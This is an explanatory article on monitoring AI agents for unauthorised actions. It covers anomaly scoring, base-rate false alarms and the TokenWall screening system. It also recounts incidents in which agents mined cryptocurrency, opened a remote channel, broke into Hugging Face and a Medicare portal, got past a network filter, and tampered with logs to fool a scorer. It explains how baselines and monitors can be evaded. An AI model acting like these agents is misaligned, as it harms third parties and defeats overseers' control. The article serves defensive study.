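Google has a companion service, Agent Platform Threat Detection, that looks for known signs of attack. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists signs such as programs that search for passwords, connections that give an outsider control of the machine, and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The monitoring process takes up to a minute to start. This appears to be the newer name for the service that becomes unavailable when a company connects an agent to Agent Gateway. The service monitors the agent's own environment, so it would probably not detect mining on sixteen new machines at another provider.

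Logs can also look normal throughout an attack. The security training organisation SANS describes a demonstration in which an agent follows hidden instructions to send material to an outside address without informing the user. The user's summary and the logs look normal, and the security team gets no alert. Google's judge might do better because it reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But the hidden text can also influence that reasoning, and might lead the judge to treat the request as normal.

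### A score for sixteen machines

The simplest baseline consists of an average and a measure of how much the numbers vary. Suppose the test agent starts three machines a night on average, with a standard deviation of one, which means that a typical night is about one machine above or below the average. If x is tonight's number, μ the average and σ the standard deviation, the anomaly score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

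A night with four machines scores (4 − 3) / 1 = 1, and a night with sixteen scores (16 − 3) / 1 = 13. A detector might raise an alarm when the score exceeds 3.

If the nightly numbers followed a bell curve, a score above 3 would occur about once in 740 nights. Real counts of machines seldom follow a bell curve closely. Under Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, scores of z or higher occur on at most 1/(1 + z²) of nights, which is one night in 10 for a score of 3 and one in 170 for a score of 13. An alarm set at 3 could therefore go off fairly often for an agent that is working properly, but a score of 13 would be rare under any distribution.

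The score also depends on what the detector counts. The unusual night has one order, like every other night, so counting orders would not flag it. If the agent instead placed fifty orders for four machines each, every order would score 1, but the night's total of 200 machines would score 197. The agent has never used a GPU, so the average and standard deviation for GPUs are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. A detector therefore needs a separate rule for the first time an agent does something.

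### When the baseline misleads

A new agent has no average to compare with, and Google's service can't enrol it until it has produced some telemetry. Even a few nights of data may not be enough. If the agent started exactly three machines on each of its first three nights, the standard deviation would be zero, and starting four the next night would be an infinite number of standard deviations above the average. An administrator could borrow a baseline from similar agents, although their jobs may differ, or use a fixed limit until there is enough history. If the agent has misbehaved since its first night, its baseline will be built from that misbehaviour.

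A legitimate change of task produces the same score as a fault. If a developer had just added tests that need GPUs, the order for sixteen machines would still score 13. To tell the two cases apart, the detector needs information from outside the count, such as the record of the developer's change. A language model might find that information by reading the session, but an attacker's note about GPUs in a code-change description might mislead the model. Sapien's policy-writing model might be misled in the same way.

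A detector has to keep updating its baseline because agents' work changes over time, but the updates can make it accept requests it should report. For example, if a detector compares each night with the previous 30, the order for sixteen machines scores 13 the first time. If nobody marks that night as abnormal, it becomes part of the history and raises both the average and the standard deviation. The same order scores about 5.0, 3.6 and 2.9 on the next three nights, so by the fourth night it no longer triggers an alarm set at 3.

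A gradual rise might never trigger an alert. An agent that added one machine every ten nights would go from three to sixteen in 130 nights, but the rise alone would put each night only about 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the previous 30. A faster rise wouldn't stand out much more, because it also increases the standard deviation. Once a steady rise has lasted 30 nights, it can add no more than about 1.8 standard deviations, however steep it is.

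One remedy is to keep a second baseline from a period that a person has reviewed, and to update it only after another review. A fixed limit is simpler when the number is obvious. The Cedar rule for the test agent would block the first order for five machines, long before the total reached sixteen.

Some agents vary so much that almost no request looks unusual. A research team's agent might start fifteen machines a day on average, with a standard deviation of twelve. For that agent, a request for sixteen machines scores 0.08, and a request for forty would score only about 2.1. Separate baselines for each kind of job would help if the jobs are regular, but each baseline would then be based on less history.

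### Screening a request before it takes effect

*Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenWall, a system that protects personal agents such as OpenClaw. TokenWall uses language models to check an agent's requests as they are made, instead of reading logs afterwards. It intercepts text just before the text enters the agent's memory, changes whom the agent acts for, or reaches a tool.

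TokenWall first runs fixed checks that block a few clear violations, such as a destructive command that nobody authorised, and flag other signs of risk, such as a password, for the next stage. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then reads a short record of the text, its source, its destination and what the owner asked for. It rates the risk and its own uncertainty on scales from 0 to 1, then allows the text, rewrites it, asks a person or blocks it. If the case is too uncertain or the possible harm too great, a larger model, Qwen3.6-Plus, decides instead. TokenWall fails closed if the small model times out or returns a malformed answer.

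The summary of the owner's request comes only from trusted sources. The system treats web pages, documents and tool replies as evidence about risk, never as the owner's wishes. This would make the attacker's note about GPUs less of a problem, provided the system classified code-change descriptions as untrusted.

Wang and colleagues tested TokenWall and seven other defences on 88 attacks and 38 harmless tasks. The table compares TokenWall with the rule-based defence OpenGuardrails and with ClawKeeper, the strongest of the other seven.

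| Result | OpenGuardrails | ClawKeeper | TokenWall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that still succeeded | 45.5% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Attacks referred to a person | 0% | 69.3% | 33.0% |
| Time per attack | 0.67 s | 64.3 s | 16.9 s |
| Harmless tasks that could still run | 100% | 92.1% | 97.4% |
| Harmless tasks referred to a person | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Time per harmless task | 0.00 s | 5.75 s | 0.69 s |

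TokenWall stopped about two more of the 88 attacks than ClawKeeper, a difference that could be chance. They differed much more in how often they interrupted people. ClawKeeper required approval for two-thirds of the harmless tasks and TokenWall for none. But TokenWall still left a third of the attacks for a person to decide. The test counted those as stopped, though they would succeed if the person approved them without reading carefully. The test used another language model, GPT-5.5, to judge which attacks had succeeded.

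The larger model handled only 15.9% of the attacks. When Wang and colleagues removed the small model and sent nearly everything to the larger one, the average time per attack rose to 74.7 seconds. When they removed the larger model, 20.4% of attacks succeeded. A second analysis in the same paper implies that the small model alone would have let through about 45 of the 88 attacks. The larger model clearly helps, but it's uncertain how much.

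A delay of 0.69 seconds wouldn't matter for the test agent, but TokenWall might still allow its order for sixteen machines. None of TokenWall's fixed checks concerns quantities, and the small model's record doesn't include how many machines the agent ordered on earlier nights. If the owner's request was "Run tonight's tests", the model would have to guess whether sixteen is too many. TokenWall's tests used attacks on personal agents and included no orders for cloud machines. Wang and colleagues also exclude denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system's resources, from TokenWall's scope.

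### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if bad requests are rare enough. Suppose a company's agents send a million requests a day, of which ten are bad. A detector catches 99% of the bad requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged request really is bad:

P(bad | alarm) = P(alarm | bad) × P(bad) / [P(alarm | bad) × P(bad) + P(alarm | good) × P(good)]

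Here P(bad) is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.00001, and P(good) is 0.99999. Then

P(bad | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

So about 1% of alarms are real. In whole numbers, the detector flags about ten bad requests and 1,000 good ones.

| Good requests wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
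| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

Only reducing false alarms would greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Catching more of the bad requests hardly changes that share. Even with perfect detection, it would still be about 1% if the false alarm rate were 0.1%.

This is a good reason for a second stage like Google's judge. Suppose the judge keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About nine real alarms and ten false ones remain, so nearly half are real, and the judge has examined about 1,010 requests instead of a million. These figures are invented, and they assume the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those of the first stage. In practice, the judge may flag an order as odd for the same reason the statistical model did.

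Grouping requests into sessions also helps. If each session contains 100 requests, the company has 10,000 sessions a day. If the ten bad requests are in ten different sessions, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of good sessions raises about ten false alarms a day, along with ten real ones. But a longer session has more chances to contain something odd, so its false-alarm rate may be higher.

Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so a customer can't use it to place the service in the table. In small tests, other systems had false-alarm rates far too high for a busy company. TokenWall stopped one of 38 harmless tasks, or 2.6%, and VIGIL, which looks for broken rules rather than anomalies, wrongly flagged 8 of 80 recorded runs. Neither test used a company's ordinary cloud traffic. Because TokenWall was tested on only 38 harmless tasks, its true rate could plausibly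 be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 14%. A tester would need about 300,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags no more than 0.001% of them.

Automatically blocking every request that raises an alarm would be hard to justify. At 0.1% false alarms, the company would block 1,000 good requests a day. Retrying helps when a check times out, but it wouldn't help here because the same request would usually get the same score. The company would block about 101 good requests for each bad one it stopped, so blocking would be worthwhile only if a bad request did more than 101 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a good one.

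However, an order that scores 13 and uses GPUs for the first time is much more likely to be a problem than one that barely exceeds 3, so a company could reasonably block or hold the first and only log the second.

### How soon someone notices, and how many alarms they examine

In May, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a guide for companies that use agents. The guide asks them to measure two things before they invest in anything else to do with detection. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a company that sells access proxies, defines them:

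- Dwell time is the time between an anomaly and the moment a person notices it.
- Coverage is the share of alerts that somebody actually investigates.

A month earlier, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) gave both measures the same priority, because Anthropic expects automation to improve them more than any others.

If the test agent orders its sixteen machines at one in the morning and a developer notices at nine, the dwell time is eight hours and the machines use 1,024 GPU-hours. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the guide's target for critical systems is to detect an anomaly within an hour. Meeting that target would reduce the total to 128 GPU-hours.

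Coverage falls quickly when most alarms are false. If each of the 1,010 daily alarms took five minutes to examine, the work would take about 84 hours, more than ten people could do in a full working day. A team that could examine only 100 would have coverage of about 10%, and if it chose them at random, it would find about one of the ten bad requests.

Anthropic recommends that companies have a language model investigate every alert first, with permission to read the records but not to change anything. It suggests starting with one rule that often raises false alarms, and comparing the model's verdicts with a human reviewer's for two weeks. If they agree often enough, a company can start using the model for the next rule.

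Because few alarms are real, the model's agreement with a reviewer is a poor test by itself. If only 1% of the alarms are real, a model that dismissed every alarm would agree with an accurate reviewer 99% of the time but miss every real one. The company needs to count separately how many of the real alarms the model identified. Two weeks may produce too few real alarms to measure this, so someone might have to add test cases.

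Both measures also have gaps. A company can calculate dwell time only for anomalies that somebody notices. It can improve its coverage by raising the alarm threshold, since fewer alarms are easier to examine, even if the detector then misses more bad requests. Anthropic also suggests running small, safe imitations of attacks to see which ones a company's logging detects. For the test agent, an administrator could place an odd order in a separate account with a tiny quota, then see whether an alarm appears and how long someone takes to respond.

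### From a log entry to a revoked credential

An alarm doesn't have to lead straight to a block. The responses below become more disruptive from top to bottom.

| Response | Effect on the order for sixteen machines | Cost if the order was legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The machines start, and a record remains for someone to examine | Almost none |
| Slow | The machines start one at a time | The tests finish late |
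| Hold for approval | Nothing starts until a person agrees | The tests wait, and a person has to review the order |
| Block | The order fails | The night's tests fail |
| Revoke | The agent's credential stops working | All of the agent's work stops, along with anything else that uses the credential |

A check can slow, hold or block a request only if it runs in the request's path. A service like Google's runs outside that path, so it can only log the anomaly and alert someone, who might then revoke the credential.

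A delay between requests doesn't slow a single large one, so the proxy has to split the test agent's order. If it started one machine every fifteen minutes, the agent would use 20 GPU-hours in the first hour instead of 128, which gives people more time to notice. In its April advice, Anthropic is sceptical of rate limits as a defence, because an attacker with an automated tool can wait. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, in its commentary on the zero-trust guide, lists rate limits among the hard boundaries that an agent can't get past by persuasion. Both views make sense, because a rate limit limits the damage from an agent that has gone wrong by accident, but a patient attacker will still get all sixteen machines if nobody is watching.

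Holding an order works well when a delay does little harm and few orders need approval. At 1,000 false alarms a day, people would soon approve orders without reading them. With a rule like OBPE's deferral, a company could hold only orders for GPUs or for more than four machines, and log the other anomalies.

Anthropic's guidance is somewhat inconsistent about who should decide on the stronger responses. The April page and the later guide both have models collect evidence and write up the incident, but leave containment to people. Yet Pomerium's summary places automatic containment at the guide's middle level of security, and Resilient Cyber reports that this level includes ending sessions and revoking credentials. A company can reconcile the two by having people decide in advance which alarms justify an automatic response. Anthropic does advise deciding beforehand who may authorise emergency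 steps, such as replacing a credential, and how quickly.

An automatic response should at least be easy to undo. Holding an order is easy to undo, and so is ending a session if the agent can restart its work. Revoking a credential is riskier, especially if several agents share it. It also doesn't shut down machines that are already running. If the test agent lost its credential after ordering the sixteen machines, it could no longer stop them, and somebody with another credential would have to.

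## ROME and the OpenAI incidents: how unauthorised activity was noticed

The test agent is invented, but developers have caught real agents using computers in ways nobody asked for. One was ROME, an open-source model for programming and other multi-step tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, briefly describes what the developers noticed while training the model on Alibaba's cloud.

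### A firewall alert during training

ROME learned partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a sandbox, calling tools and running code, and a program scores the result. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system called ROCK manages the sandboxes and can run tens of thousands at once. ROCK's design already included a small policy proxy that controls each sandbox's outgoing traffic.

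Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing many calculations. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly set rule for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

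The team then compared the times of the alerts with its own system records and training logs. The odd traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it. The team needed both the firewall's record and the agent's logs, because the firewall's record could identify a server but not an agent, and the team had to know when the traffic occurred to find its cause in the logs.

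When many sandboxes run at once, some agent is nearly always calling a tool, so an alert that coincides with a tool call is fairly weak evidence that the call caused it. The logs make the team's conclusion believable, but the account omits the number of alerts and how many coincided with tool calls.

The team reports that in one case the agent opened a remote-access channel from a cloud machine to an outside address. It also used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training and raised costs.

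### The team's explanation and remedies

Nobody had prompted the agent to do either activity, and its tasks didn't require them. The team calls them "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" normally means useful for another goal, but the team doesn't show how mining could have raised the agent's score.

The agent might instead have run a program that contained a hidden miner, since the team built many of its tasks from public code. In that case, the logs would still show the agent starting the step that led to the traffic. A hidden miner explains the remote-access channel less well, because the team says that the agent set it up and used it. Comparing the scores of episodes with and without mining would have helped to test the team's explanation.

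The team describes remedies that change the model's training. It sorted the unsafe behaviour in its logs into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and failures to be open about what the agent was doing. It then built tasks with similar hazards hidden in them. In one, something in an ordinary code-editing job nudges the agent to change protected system files. The team also produced examples of safe behaviour on these tasks and used them in later training.

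The account gives no figures on whether this reduced the behaviour and mentions no change to the firewall or the sandboxes' proxy. It also omits the date, the number of GPUs, how long the mining lasted, and whether the firewall blocked the traffic or only flagged it.

For proxy designers, the most important missing detail is how ROCK's own proxy was configured at the time. If its rules allowed the traffic, the team needed better rules. If the traffic left by another route, the team lacked complete mediation. The proxy might also have been off.

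### Diverting machines instead of ordering them

ROME mined on GPUs that the team had already set up, so it did not need to send a cloud provider any request for machines. The Cedar rule that limits the test agent to four small machines would therefore have had no such request to block.

| Check | An order for sixteen GPU machines | Mining on GPUs that the agent can already use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on tool arguments | Can refuse the number and type | Has only a call to run some code |
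| Provider's permissions and quotas | Can refuse the order | Don't apply, because nothing new starts |
| List of allowed destinations | Lets the order through to the provider's usual address | Blocks a mining service that isn't on the list |
| Usage meter | Records new machines | Records unexplained work on old ones |
| Bill | Rises | May stay the same if the company pays by the hour |

A usage meter can miss diverted GPUs if it measures only how busy they are. Suppose a research team has 128 GPUs, and a training run normally completes 640 steps in ten hours (1,280 GPU-hours), or 0.5 steps per GPU-hour. If an agent diverts sixteen of the GPUs to mining, all 128 are still busy, so the meter's reading doesn't change. But steps per GPU-hour fall to 0.44, because the run now completes only about 560 steps in the same ten hours.

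Even that measure would miss an agent that mined only on idle GPUs. *Let It Flow* describes how GPUs can be underused during training while a few slow attempts finish. Mining in those gaps might not slow the run, and a manager might mistake the higher GPU use for efficient training. Recording which program is using each GPU would be more reliable.

Giving a sandbox access only to the GPUs its task needs would be simpler still. The account doesn't explain how an agent in a sandbox came to control the training GPUs.

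### Three incidents at OpenAI

The agents in three OpenAI incidents in 2026 were also in training, testing or internal use. The delay in the table is the time from the agent's action until the developer recognised it.

| Incident | Date | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | An agent read non-public files; OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records | Up to 55 days |
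| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Agents broke into production systems and copied private code | 9 days from the start |
| Training run | 20 September | An agent got past a network filter, and OpenAI stopped the run | At most 5 days |

The September figure is an upper limit because OpenAI had reported the event by 25 September. According to the Press Trust of India, the agent had contacted an outside chatbot.

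According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, Google is at least the fourth large developer to acknowledge in 2026 that one of its models had entered real systems, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### Hugging Face: several alerts before anyone made the connection

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the agents reached the internet and searched for the test's answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

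People at OpenAI had noticed related activity well before the attack.

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The report gives no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
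| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
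| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and recognised the connection |

The last step involved some luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that the company had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. As with ROME, investigators had to combine two separate records before they could identify the agents.

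Dwell time is a poor measure of what went wrong here, because a company could have a short dwell time and still let a dangerous test continue. Somebody noticed the scanning in June, two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

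### Which monitors were running

OpenAI reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool in the research environment raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. It also reports that the test agents ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that it gives its public models, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research work.

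OpenAI says its current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also reports that, in early experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what had happened. The report gives no false-alarm rate for either check, and because bad runs are rare, even a low rate could mean that most alerts are false.

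A new rule for how staff respond may help more. The monitoring software should notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, much like a proxy that fails closed. In June, on-call staff let the run continue even though they had traced the scanning to it.

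The rule could still be too slow for agents that act within minutes. On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. The report doesn't mention any attempt to use those credentials to interfere with the tool, but Anderson's tamper-proof condition is meant to prevent this kind of exposure.

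Agents in the same run also used stolen credentials to create public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. These pass traffic from the internet to a company's servers. Unlike ROME's mining, this required requesting new cloud resources, so a rule at the cloud provider's interface could have refused the requests. OpenAI has since added controls against internet-facing load balancers.

### Why the agents looked for answers elsewhere

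OpenAI's explanation for the attack has more evidence behind it than the ROME team's explanation for the mining. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for finding unintended routes to an answer, and that this behaviour had become more common as that training went on.

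Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to examine the agents' behaviour on behalf of two outside groups that study risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research. They reported their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. The agents' efforts to make the test's scorer accept false solutions included attempts to tamper with logs.

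Those attempts matter because the investigators relied on logs too. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the records its scoring programs and monitors received. It also says that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and that there was little sign they were trying to mislead human reviewers. If the agents had been able to edit the stored logs, matching those logs against alerts, as ROME's developers did, might have led investigators to the wrong cause.

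OpenAI also decided which events the outside investigators would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period examined as 7 to 13 July, while the investigators' web page gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out an earlier intrusion in Australia, the first messages in May and the load balancers on 19 July.

### The Medicare portal: a break-in that nobody noticed

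On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

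The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

A destination list would have helped little, because researchers use the portal for ordinary public statistics, and an agent studying health spending has a good reason to visit it. The portal's refusals were a better clue. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had clearly been telling the agent "no". A monitor that checked replies as well as requests might have flagged a run of refusals followed by a success.

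Nobody seems to have noticed the intrusion into the Australian government portal at the time. The Insider, citing Reuters, reports that the government set up a taskforce to find out, among other things, why its systems had missed it. OpenAI found the intrusion only after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed old records of billions of training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI's technical report, published two weeks later, concentrates on Hugging Face and doesn't mention the portal.

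The warning was slow to reach the prime minister's office and the public. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of it on 23 September, when SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported Albanese's announcement.

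The government announced the intrusion fourteen weeks after it happened. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to record it and about four more to tell Australia, and the government took another two to tell the public. Better monitoring of the agent could have shortened only the first of these delays.

Australia plans to require AI companies by law to report misaligned behaviour and security incidents immediately. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose them. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government has accepted every recommendation of a review into the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a reporting law.

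HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the length of the reporting period is unclear, and that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. If the period starts only when a company discovers an incident, the law would cover the four weeks OpenAI took to write its email but not the eight weeks before that. A company that rarely checked its agents' old records would also have less to report.
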